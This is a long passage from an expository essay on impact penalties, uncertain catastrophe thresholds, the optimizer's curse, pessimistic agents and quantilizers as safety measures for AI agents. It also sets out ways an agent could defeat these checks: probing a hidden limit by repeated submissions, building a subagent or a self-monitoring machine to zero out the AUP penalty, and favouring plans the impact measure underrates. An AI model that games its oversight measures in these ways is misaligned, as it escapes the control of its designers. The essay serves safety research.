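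Starting from a tight limit can even lead designers to the wrong plan. At the chemical plant, the poisonous reaction makes about 12 units of output per tonne of waste, and the harmless one makes fewer than 2. If the designers raise the permitted waste from zero, the agent prefers the poisonous reaction until the limit reaches about 59 tonnes. Designers who are content with an output of 49 stop at 4 tonnes, all of it poison. Their safety margin halves the 8 tonnes that the plant would release under a limit of 10, but with no limit the plant would have released only oxygen.

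### Where a factor of 10 could come from

The theorem's inputs are easier to supply than a full account of human values, which TurnTrout presents as its main advantage. The designers needn't know all the plans available to the agent, or how badly the proxy goal overrates a catastrophe, because the formula already assumes that a catastrophe could score a perfect 1. They do have to estimate the factor between catastrophes and reasonable plans. TurnTrout concedes that this reasoning will remain informal, but argues that it will at least be about the right quantity.

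Three of the four numbers concern the designers' own task. The designers can decide what counts as satisfactory, describe an ordinary plan that achieves it, and estimate that plan's impact in paperclips. The fourth, I_cat, has to lie below the impact of every catastrophic plan, including those that nobody has thought of. Someone has to judge which plans are catastrophic, and that takes some knowledge of what people value, even if the impact measure contains none.

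A factor of 10 also means something only relative to the formula used to measure impact. If designers square the measure, the factor becomes 100 and the guaranteed buffer in the simple version grows from 3 to 30, even though the plans themselves haven't changed. Designers can use this, and squaring the charge did widen the safe range for the agent with four plans. But squaring also magnifies errors. If the original measure gives a plan half its correct value, the squared measure gives it a quarter. Squaring doesn't help when a catastrophe has the same measured impact as ordinary work.

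Turner argues for a large factor because he thinks catastrophes require power. He said his scheme avoids catastrophe if catastrophes require gaining, for example, ten times as much power as reasonable policies do. The ten is only an illustration, and the real factor depends on the disputed gap between ordinary plans and takeovers. Krakovna's laboratory example, in which one of the AI's viruses escapes, has no such gap. The plan that kills most life on Earth differs from routine lab work by a lapse in handling, so a measure of power would give the two nearly the same score. At the end of his series of posts, Turner put 85% on his concept of impact preventing catastrophe if the conjecture about power is true, and 25% on there being a simple formula that avoids catastrophe.

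Designers could try to check the factor by running the measure on imagined disasters, such as a coup, an engineered pandemic or the collapse of a power grid. Each test shows only that I_cat is no higher than that disaster's score, so testing can only lower their estimate of I_cat. If reasonable plans have an impact of 10, a thousand imagined disasters that all score above 100 don't rule out one that scores 12.

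## Uncertainty about where catastrophe begins

Designers who can't rule out a disaster with an impact of 12 have a range of possible thresholds, some likelier than others, instead of a single one on which to base a limit. They could give the agent that range and penalize it for the risk of crossing the real threshold. The agent would then have a reason to choose lower-impact plans even among those that no rule forbids.

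### How doubt creates a graded penalty

Let T be the unknown catastrophe threshold, and let F(x) be the probability that T is x or lower. Suppose that the agent knows every plan's true impact and is unsure only about T, since errors in measuring impact raise different problems. A plan with an impact of x then causes a catastrophe with probability F(x). If a catastrophe costs D, in the same units as the agent's score, the agent maximizes

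u(x) − D · F(x)

If everyone knew that T was 100, F would jump from 0 to 1 there, and an agent facing a large D would go right up to the edge. When T is uncertain, F rises gradually and so does the expected loss. The charge for one more unit of impact is D · f(x), where f(x) is the probability density of T at x, or roughly the chance that the threshold lies within the next unit. The agent adds impact until

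u′(x) = D · f(x)

The left side is the extra score from one more unit, and the right side is the extra expected loss.

If the square-root agent's score is capped at 1, then u(x) = min(1, √x / 10) and impact beyond 100 adds nothing. If T is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, its density is 0.01 in that range and zero below it.

With D = 1, each unit above 50 adds 0.01 to the expected loss and at most 0.007 to the agent's gain, so the agent stops at exactly 50, the lowest possible threshold. With D = 0.5, each unit adds 0.005 to the expected loss, and the gain per unit falls to 0.005 only when x reaches 100. The agent therefore goes to 100 and accepts a 50% chance of catastrophe.

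The agent stays at 50 for any D above about 0.71, even a million. Its belief gives no probability to a threshold below 50, so it sees no risk in using everything up to that point, and the bottom of the range works like a hard limit. If the designers were wrong and the threshold is really 45, the agent causes a catastrophe while believing that it has taken no risk.

### The size of the loss and the lower tail

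A bell-shaped probability distribution has no sharp lower end. Suppose T is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Loss D | Impact the agent chooses | Score | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 0.83 | 6% |
| 10 | 48 | 0.70 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 34 | 0.58 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 0.47 | 0.005% |

With D = 1,000, the agent stops at an impact of about 22, less than a quarter of the way to the most likely threshold. An agent with u(x) = x/100, which was all-or-nothing under a flat charge, also stops at about 22. The charge now rises steeply as impact approaches the likely thresholds, so even an agent with steady gains chooses an intermediate impact. This also prevents much of the harm below the threshold, although the formula doesn't include that harm.

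Somebody still has to choose D, though. A score of 1 is the best possible result on the proxy goal, so D = 1,000 means a catastrophe counts as a thousand times as bad as losing all the paperclips. The end of human control is surely worse than that, but a large enough D stops the agent from doing anything. Choosing this one number is much easier than writing down human values, but it's still a judgement about what people value.

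D also has to grow with the length of the job. Suppose an agent with the uniform belief will work at the same impact for ten years, earning its score every year but running the risk of crossing the threshold only once. Its extra score is then ten times as large while the expected loss stays the same, so a D of 5 has the same effect that 0.5 had before, and the agent chooses an impact of 100.

The other input is the probability that the designers give to very low thresholds. Suppose they are 99% confident in the bell curve, but spread the remaining 1% evenly between 0 and 100 in case they have misunderstood something. This raises the density by only 0.0001. But with D = 1,000, each unit of impact now adds at least 0.1 to the expected loss, so the agent stops at 0.25 instead of 22 and its score falls from 0.47 to 0.05.

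No plausible amount of testing could settle whether that probability should be 1%, 0.1% or zero, yet the agent's usefulness depends on it. Designers who set it to zero because the agent would otherwise be useless are choosing the probability to get the result they want.

More uncertainty about the threshold can make an agent either more or less cautious. Widening the bell curve makes low thresholds more likely, so the agent stops earlier. But if designers widen the uniform range only at the top, from 50–150 to 50–250, the density falls to 0.005. An agent with D = 1 then goes to 100 instead of stopping at 50, and accepts a 25% chance of catastrophe.

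### When the agent looks for the threshold

An agent that holds back because it is unsure where catastrophe begins has a lot to gain from finding out. With the bell-curve belief and D = 1,000, it scores 0.47 at an impact of 22. If it could learn T exactly, it would raise its impact to just below T, or to 100 if T is above 100. Its average score would rise to about 0.96, and its average impact to about 92. So this agent gains more from research than a reckless one whose impact was already 69.

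Even imperfect research can have this effect. If it cuts the standard deviation from 20 to 5 and leaves the mean at 100, the agent moves from 22 to about 78. The designers might want this, since the agent is more useful and still considers itself safe. But it brings back most of the sub-threshold harm and uses up the margin for error. If the threshold is really at 75, the better-informed agent crosses it, whereas it would have been safe at 22.

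The agent could also raise its impact a little at a time to see what happens. Designers do the same when they loosen a limit step by step, and it helps only if something goes visibly wrong before the catastrophe. With the uniform belief, going from 50 to 100 in fifty small steps has the same 50% chance of catastrophe as going there in one jump. Each safe step shows only that the threshold is somewhere in the rest of the range, so the next step is slightly riskier.

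*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) models a planner who chooses a carbon tax without knowing the temperature at which the climate will change permanently. The planner considers every temperature from the highest already reached up to 4.27°C equally likely to be the threshold, which gave an expected threshold of 2.5°C in 2005. As the world warms without crossing the threshold, the planner rules out the temperatures already passed, so the chance that another 0.1°C of warming will cross it rises from about 3% at 1°C to about 8% at 3°C.

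In Lemoine and Traeger's model, warming peaks at 3.3°C under the best policy if there is no tipping point. If crossing the threshold would double the warming caused by a given rise in carbon dioxide, the best policy raises the 2015 carbon tax from about $10 to $13.50 per tonne, and warming peaks at 2.8°C. The published version, *Watch your step* (2014), also reports that tipping points lower peak warming under the best policy by up to 0.5°C.

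A peak of 2.8°C is still above the expected threshold, and the planner believes the best path has nearly a 60% chance of crossing the threshold. Lemoine and Traeger's planner resembles the agent with D = 0.5 because the tipping point makes warming worse without ending the economy, so the loss is too small to keep the planner away from it.

They also found something close to crowding. When temperature responds to emissions immediately, the best policy eventually holds the world for most of a century at the highest temperature already found to be safe. Going higher risks crossing the threshold, and going lower gives up output for little benefit. The best policy no longer does this when temperature responds slowly, as it does in reality, because holding temperature steady would require emissions to change a lot from year to year.

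Delay makes probing more dangerous too. Lemoine and Traeger note that slow warming can carry the world over a threshold even after the concentration of carbon dioxide has stabilized. An agent whose effects take years to appear could pass the threshold several steps before anything went wrong. Warnings may also be unreliable. In a model by Tankov (2025), people don't know how much carbon the world can emit before a tipping point, and they detect the tipping point only through noisy measurements. The best policy alternates between strong and weak effort as the perceived danger changes. An agent with noisy warnings might likewise pull back after an alarm and return when it fades.

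### A line that designers hide

In the cases so far, nobody knows where the threshold T is. Designers could also choose a line well below any likely catastrophe and not tell the agent where it is. An agent that crossed it would lose its score or be switched off. This differs from real uncertainty about T because the agent can lose only what the designers can take away. In the formula, the loss D from a catastrophe could be a million, but an agent with a score between 0 and 1 can lose at most 1 by crossing a hidden line.

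Suppose that the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the agent loses its whole score if it crosses. The agent maximizes

u(x) · (1 − x/100)

and chooses an impact of about 33. A known line at 50, the average position of the hidden one, would have let it go to 50. So hiding the line makes the agent more careful, but it still crosses a third of the time. Its average score is about 0.38, compared with 0.71 under the known line.

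Firms face a similar situation when larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), greater legal uncertainty then harms even firms that don't mind risk.

Uncertainty about where catastrophe begins doesn't help much if the range is narrow. An agent that knows the threshold is between 80 and 100 units of harm will cause exactly 80.

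The line also has to stay secret. If the designers' software rejects plans over the line without penalty, the agent can submit one with an impact of 50, then one of 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and so on. Seven submissions locate the line to within one unit. Drawing a new line for every submission prevents this search, but the agent can keep submitting a plan with an impact of 90 until the software draws a line above 90, which takes ten tries on average. Designers would have to penalize rejections. A penalty of 0.1 per rejection lowers the impact the agent chooses to about 60.

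The form of the penalty also matters, and a model from the economics of law is useful here. A firm often doesn't know in advance how a court will interpret a rule such as "reasonable care". Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled such a firm choosing a level of risky behaviour x, such as the danger a railway's sparks pose to neighbouring fields. The court later sets a standard, and a firm that exceeded it pays the full damage L(x). The firm therefore chooses x to maximize its benefit minus F(x) · L(x), where F(x) is the probability that the standard turns out to be below x.

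Uncertainty about how strict courts will be pushes a firm in two directions. The firm might escape liability, so it expects to bear only part of the damage it causes and takes too much risk. But a little extra care also raises its chance of paying nothing, which gives it a reason to be more careful than society would want. Either effect can be larger, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell show that firms are most likely to be too careless when the ideal level of risk is close to zero, which is where most people would want an AI's risk of catastrophe to be.

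If the firm pays only for the damage beyond what the standard allowed, the second effect disappears and uncertainty always makes the firm take too much risk, because a slight violation costs it almost nothing. Designers who hide a line should therefore attach a substantial penalty to any crossing, instead of one that starts at zero and grows with the size of the violation.

Calfee and Craswell also consider a fixed fine, which gives the same equation as the agent with an uncertain threshold, with the fine in place of D. It lets designers work backwards, because the loss that makes an agent stop at a chosen x is

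D = u′(x) / f(x)

Stopping the square-root agent at 25 under the bell-curve belief takes a D of about 570 if the standard deviation is 20, but only about 56 if it is 25. A modest disagreement about the spread therefore changes the right penalty tenfold. The formula also corrects an older recommendation to divide the harm by the probability of punishment. Calfee and Craswell show that this recommendation is right only in special cases, such as when the offender has just two choices. They returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

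### Why groups fail at an uncertain threshold

Two experiments seem to show that people abandon caution entirely when they are uncertain where a threshold lies. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

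When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after the students had contributed, the average group gave only 77 chips. Nine groups were certain to fail, and the tenth had a 93% chance of failing. Students in these groups proposed higher targets than the others, 166 chips on average compared with 152, but gave about half as much.

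The second experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), tested how sensitive cooperation is to uncertainty about the threshold, using 500 students and five ranges of possible thresholds centred on 150 chips. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, the €1 price minus the €0.05 the chip would have paid back. If the group had been contributing just enough to be safe, this raises the chance of disaster by one divided by the width of the range.

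| Threshold | Expected loss to the student who holds back a chip | Expected loss to the whole group | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15 | €150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | €15 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | €7.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | €5 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | €1.50 | 0 of 10 |

A student gains by holding back once their own expected loss falls below €0.95, which happens when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. The results changed where the theory predicted. With a range of 10, the six groups that weren't certain to succeed still had at least a 30% chance of success. With a range of 20, every group failed. Barrett had argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a known threshold can enforce an agreement by itself, since nobody gains by causing the disaster.

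The students, like the agent, were comparing a gain with a loss multiplied by a probability density. But a single decision-maker who cared about all ten students would contribute all 200 chips, even at the widest range. Holding back a chip saves the group only €0.50, because the chip would have paid €0.05 to each of ten people, and it costs the group at least €1.50 in expected loss. The collapse, with its inflated pledges and missing trust, comes from splitting the decision among people who each bear a tenth of the loss, so it isn't evidence that a single agent would ignore an uncertain threshold.

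A single agent can still end up in a student's position if its objective counts only part of the loss. Suppose the true loss is 5 and the uniform belief from 50 to 150 is correct. An agent that counts the whole loss stops at 50, while one that counts a tenth of it goes to 100. Uncertainty about the threshold restrains an agent only if crossing it would lower the agent's own score, so it does not restrain an agent whose proxy goal leaves people out entirely and therefore counts none of the loss. The students' problem would also return in full if several agents with separate goals shared one threshold.

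### Agents that dislike risk

A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed outcome to a gamble with the same average. The usual model is diminishing marginal utility, in which each extra bit of score is worth less than the one before. In a discussion of risk-averse AIs published by Forethought, a research organisation, one participant points out that an agent can be risk-averse in this way and still maximize expected utility. This kind of risk aversion changes what the agent values but leaves its reasoning about chances the same.

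Risk aversion should make an agent more careful when it doesn't know where the catastrophe threshold is. With the threshold anywhere from 0 to 100, the risk-neutral agent went to 33, while an agent that values a score of s at √s goes to 20. Calfee and Craswell also argue that risk-averse firms take more care under uncertain standards when they would have to pay for the full damage.

The effect on a real threshold is less clear. An agent whose formula already includes D becomes more cautious if it is risk-averse, much as if the designers had set a larger D. But Lemoine and Traeger note that when a disaster is likely and costly to prevent, a risk-averse planner may prefer to save its wealth for the aftermath. They also studied ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, and found that an extreme amount raised the best 2015 carbon tax by only about 6%. In *Ambiguous tipping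 points* (2016), they again found that ambiguity aversion raises the tax. In Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment, most of the students reported being risk-averse, but this had no visible effect on what they did.

Risk aversion also does little to restrain an agent that is sure to win. The same Forethought discussion quotes a passage conceding that its argument fails for AIs "powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success". Another commenter thought that diminishing marginal utility was needed to stop an AI from finishing its task and then using the world's resources to make sure that it had measured the result correctly. Diminishing marginal utility seems unlikely to help when a goal is either achieved or not, like the full cauldron. Raising the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth the same to a risk-averse agent as to a risk-neutral one, because with only two outcomes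 there is no range of scores over which utility could diminish.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that needs neither an impact measure nor an estimate of T. It has many world-models, which are possible descriptions of how its surroundings respond to its actions, and it updates the probability of each as it learns. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. If β is 0.95, the agent selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds 95%. It then finds the worst result that any of those models predicts for each course of action, and chooses the action whose worst result is best.

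Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who could be a person. At every step, the agent compares its worst case with an estimate of what the mentor could achieve. If the estimate is sufficiently higher, or if every action has a worst case of zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

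Their main safety result is that for any event E, within broad limits on how hard it is to detect, a pessimistic enough agent will probably never be the one to cause E for the first time. The proof uses a twin of the true world-model that is identical except that all reward stops forever once E happens. Everything the agent observes before E fits both models equally well. If the twin is among the models the agent considers, any action that causes E has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

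This addresses the problem of an agent that gathers evidence until it can again act just below the catastrophe threshold. Evidence could reduce the other agent's doubt about T, but only E itself would distinguish the twin from the truth. The designers don't need to describe E or even to have thought of it.

The guarantee has a price, which depends on the probability that the agent gives the twin at the start. Call it w. The probability that the agent never causes E first is at least

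1 − (1 − β) / w

If w is one in a million, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999, and an agent that pessimistic takes a huge number of strange possibilities seriously. Designers can raise the agent's confidence in the true model by letting the mentor act for a while first, but this raises the twin's probability only in proportion to the true model's. So someone still has to set β and the starting probabilities, which are the equivalent of D and the lower tail. Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent is impractical to compute except with very simple world-models. They offer it as an ideal that practical systems might approximate.

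A pessimistic agent's protection against harm below the threshold depends on the mentor's record. If the mentor once diverted 2 units of the town's water during a drought, doing so again isn't unprecedented, and an agent that expects a reward for it may divert 2 units whenever it can. The hundredth diversion would count as a new event, since an event can depend on the whole history, but a twin model in which things turn bad only at that point is odd, and the agent would probably give it a tiny starting probability.

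Cohen and Hutter have a simpler example of the same drift. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. The mentor has shown the agent both actions many times, so neither is new to it. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, and an observer who keeps count can eventually tell that the mentor isn't making all the choices.

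## Errors in measured impact and how hard the agent searches

An agent that means to stop at an impact of 22 relies on an impact measure that can only estimate each plan's impact, and some of the estimates will be wrong. The agent uses these estimates to choose its plan, which favours plans whose impact is underestimated. Designers therefore can't just widen the safety margin by the size of a typical error, as they could if the errors fell evenly on all the plans the agent might carry out.

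### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three investments are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimates of them are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that investment will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

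The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

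Under an impact limit, the dangerous errors are underestimates. Suppose catastrophe begins at 100, a plan has a true impact of 110, and the measure's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Under a hard limit of 90, the plan passes only if the measure underestimates its impact by at least 20, which happens 2.3% of the time.

If the agent considers 100 such plans and the errors are independent, the chance that the limit stops all of them is 0.97725¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, so at least one catastrophic plan passes about 90% of the time. The square-root agent, whose score is √x / 10, would also prefer such a plan, because a true impact of 110 scores 1.05 and a true impact of 90 scores 0.95. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone or know that the estimate is wrong.

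A graded penalty has the same weakness. The earlier result that no plan with an impact above 1/λ can beat doing nothing applies only to measured impact. With λ = 0.01, a plan with a utility of 1 and a true impact of 110 should score −0.10. But among 100 such plans, the lowest measured impact averages about 85, which gives a score of 0.15, so an agent whose only alternative is to do nothing would carry out that plan. If the agent also had a harmless plan with a score of 0.25, it would usually choose the harmless one. Among a million catastrophic plans, though, the lowest measured impact averages about 61, which gives a score of 0.39, and the agent would usually choose a catastrophic plan instead.

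### How much margin a larger search needs

Designers can compensate by lowering the limit. The table gives the highest limit that keeps the chance of any catastrophic plan passing at 5%, assuming each has a true impact of 110. The heavy-tailed errors have the same standard deviation of 10 but follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes very large errors much more common.

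| Number of catastrophic plans | Limit with normal errors | Limit with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 96 |
| 100 | 77 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 66 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 57 | none |

If errors are normally distributed, the margin grows slowly with the number of plans searched. Going from 100 plans to a million takes 20 units off the allowance, and going on to a billion takes off about 11 more. This is a decent result for impact limits, because designers could set the margin for a far larger search than they expect and still leave the agent something to do. At a limit of 57, the square-root agent scores about 0.75 if its estimates for safe plans are accurate.

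Heavy-tailed errors look slightly better for a single plan but are much worse when the agent considers many. Once it considers more than about 325 catastrophic plans, there is a more than 5% chance that the measure misses the whole impact of at least one. That plan has a measured impact of zero, so it passes any limit. Designers who tested the measure on a few dozen plans would have trouble telling the two kinds of error apart, because the errors that matter are too rare to appear in the test.

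These figures assume that the errors are independent, but they often won't be. Twenty yes-or-no choices produce about a million versions of a plan, but the versions share most of their steps, so the measure will probably make similar mistakes about all of them. If half of the variance of the errors is common to all 100 plans, the chance that at least one passes a limit of 90 falls from 90% to about 38%. If every plan has exactly the same error, the chance is 2.3%, whether there is one plan or a million.

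Correlation also has a drawback. When a shared error does occur, it lets through every plan of that kind, and comparing the plans with each other won't reveal it. For example, a measure that ignored biological harm would underestimate the impact of every plan involving a dangerous virus. Designers might be able to repair such a fault after finding a single example, which they can't do with a million unrelated errors, but they have to find it before the agent acts on such a plan.

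Random errors would matter much less if Turner is right that a wide gap separates ordinary plans from catastrophic ones. Suppose the least harmful catastrophe had a true impact of 1,000 and the standard deviation of the errors grew to 100. A plan with that impact would need an error of about nine standard deviations to pass a limit of 90. This essentially never happens with normal errors, but it happens about once in 3,600 such plans with the heavy-tailed errors in the table. Among 10,000 independent plans of this kind, at least one would pass about 94% of the time.

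### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend a different remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a belief about how the true values are spread and pulls each estimate towards what is typical. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that their method is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data on all the options help to determine what is typical.

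Suppose that plans of a certain kind have true impacts that average 110, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the measure's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate of a plan's true impact is then halfway between its measured impact and 110. A plan measured at 90 probably has a true impact of about 100, so it has an even chance of being catastrophic. To reduce that chance to 5%, designers would need a measured impact of about 67 or less.

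That figure doesn't depend on how many plans the agent has considered, because the correction already allows for low estimates often being mistakes. But it does depend on the designers being right about the typical plan, and they may have little evidence about that if the agent comes up with plans nobody has seen before.

A plan's score is also evidence of its impact. For the square-root agent, a plan with an impact of 80 should score 0.89, so if a plan measures 80 but scores 1.05, the measure has probably underestimated its impact. Designers who knew how the score usually rises with impact could reject plans that score unexpectedly well. But they would also reject some plans that are simply clever, which are the plans they built a strong optimizer to find.

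### Plans that fool the measure

Random errors can let a catastrophic plan through, but a capable agent can also look for plans that make the measure wrong. Turner found an example of this in his own measure, AUP, which tracks how much the agent's actions change its ability to achieve auxiliary goals.

Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which seems a good stand-in for power because an agent that gathers resources or prevents people from shutting it down becomes better able to survive. The agent could still avoid the penalty by building a machine that monitors its behaviour and interferes whenever it starts to pursue survival, holding it to the level of success it could have had at the beginning. Its measured ability to survive would never change, so the penalty would stay at zero while the agent gained as much power as it liked for its main goal.

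Turner's fix for these auxiliary loopholes is to use the main goal as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power because power helps it achieve its main goal, so it can't gain that advantage without changing the ability being measured. Krakovna criticized this version of AUP for ignoring an escaped virus, so the fix protects better against power-seeking but less well against accidents.

It also required further changes, which led Turner to this penalty:

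penalty = λ · max(V(after the action) − V(after waiting), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, waiting))

V is the most reward the agent can expect for its main goal from a given situation, and Q(now, waiting) is the most it can expect if it first does nothing for one step. The numerator leaves out the reward for the current step, so the agent can collect that reward without being penalized. It also counts only increases, because a mild agent often takes actions that lower the reward it can expect later.

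The denominator is there because a very capable agent may already be close to the most it could achieve. Suppose its best action leads to an expected reward of 0.95 and waiting a step first would lead to 0.94, with no reward in the current step. A penalty scaled by the agent's existing prospects would be λ × 0.01 / 0.94, or about 1% of λ. In Turner's version, the penalty is λ × 0.01 / 0.01, or all of λ. The agent therefore faces a large penalty for following its best plan closely, however small the remaining gains are.

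In a gridworld with an off-switch, an agent using an earlier form of AUP disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. With the new penalty, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that leaving out the current reward is safe only if it's safe for the agent to get as much reward as it can at each step.

### Armstrong's subagent

Stuart Armstrong found a way around the new penalty too, which compares the agent's actions with doing nothing. A commenter named Ofer had raised the problem earlier. The agent builds a subagent to pursue the main goal, then does nothing itself. Its actions no longer differ from the baseline, so it is never penalized again.

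Armstrong's trick also removes the penalty for building the subagent, which should be large because each step brings the main goal closer. Suppose building it takes three turns. If the agent finishes on turn 3, the program makes the subagent hold the original agent back for one turn and start pursuing the goal on turn 5. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes on turn 4, the subagent skips the delay and also starts on turn 5. Continuing and pausing therefore have the same value at every turn, so the penalty for continuing is zero.

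Turner's check against actions that don't advance the main goal should catch this exact version, because continuing gains nothing over pausing. But the agent could probably make the programmed delay slightly shorter than a turn. Each step of the construction would then advance the goal slightly more than pausing would, pass the check and incur only a small penalty.

Armstrong argued that an agent can undermine AUP if it can restrict its own future actions, because the measure depends on what the agent could do later. Turner largely agreed, but he expected further design changes to deal with the problem, since earlier objections that had seemed fatal had turned out to be solvable. He conceded that the problem had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was hard.

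A safety margin doesn't help here. If building the subagent has a measured impact of zero, it passes a limit of 1 as easily as a limit of 90. Starting with a strict limit and loosening it slowly doesn't help either. Suppose a plan whose impact is measured correctly has a utility of 0.9 and an impact of 10, while the subagent plan has a utility of 1, a measured impact of zero and a true impact of 100. At λ = 1, the first plan scores −9.1 and the subagent plan scores 1. The designers expect the agent to do nothing at this setting, but it builds the subagent and causes a catastrophe on the first run.

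### Choosing from what people would do

The trouble so far comes from combining an imperfect measure with an agent that takes the best plan it can find. One response is to have the agent search less hard. The simplest way is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. But a satisficing agent has no reason to avoid extreme plans, and building a second agent that maximizes the score may be an easy way to get a good-enough result.

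Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise version called a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the agent's place, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by their score on the proxy goal and chooses at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the person might take.

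MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, describes an AI that is meant to cure cancer and discovers that raising the rate of some other fatal disease would reduce cancer deaths. A maximizer might do this, but a quantilizer probably won't, because doctors almost never would.

The bound on harm takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and S(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D. The quantilizer has to choose one of them, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get a probability of zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever is left over. For every action, then,

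S(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the true harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the trusted distribution) / q

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the person it imitates, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. This holds without anyone measuring impact or defining a catastrophe. If a person would choose a disastrous plan once in a million tries, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000, even if the plan scores better than every other and every impact measure wrongly rates it as low-impact. For the same reason, a quantilizer would rarely build Armstrong's subagent unless people often build such things.

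Unlike a limit aimed at catastrophes, the bound also covers harm below the catastrophe threshold. If the people who normally run the factory divert 0.01 units of the town's water on average, a 0.01-quantilizer diverts at most 1 unit on average. That could still be a quarter of the town's supply, so the bound is reassuring only when the trusted behaviour is very safe or q is fairly large.

### What searching less hard costs

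*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in a form that shows how small q should be. If the proxy goal leaves out some harms, and these total k on average when people act normally, then the quantilizer's true result is at least its average score minus k/q.

Suppose the scores of people's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2. With k = 0.001, the guarantee is as follows.

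| q | Average score | Largest possible hidden harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 | 0 |

The guarantee is best at q = √(2k), or about 0.045 here. Making the agent search harder raises its score further, but the possible harm grows faster. To find this setting, designers would have to estimate k, which means judging how much harm from ordinary behaviour isn't counted in the goal. This is easier than listing every harm, since people have a lot of experience of ordinary behaviour.

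A quantilizer is also much less useful when the task requires something people rarely do. If a person would come up with a cure once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000. Raising that chance to nearly 1 takes a q of about one in a million, and then the bound allows a million times the ordinary harm. So quantilizers are best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well, where the agent's job is to reliably match a person's better attempts.

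Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxy goals. A car in a valley earned reward for moving to the right instead of reaching the finish, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball game let the player raise the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from 901 human demonstrations of the car task, 3,835 of the hopping task and 380 of the pinball task. They beat the agents that maximized the proxy goal on all three. In the hopping task, for example, the maximizing agent leaned forward and fell over.

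The quantilizers compared less favorably with plain imitation. On the hopping task, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than an imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q didn't improve on it much. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The experiments were small, and the quantilizers had to approximate the trusted distribution from limited data, so the results are weak evidence about what a well-built quantilizer could do. They suggest that most of the safety came from copying people and that the extra optimization often added little.

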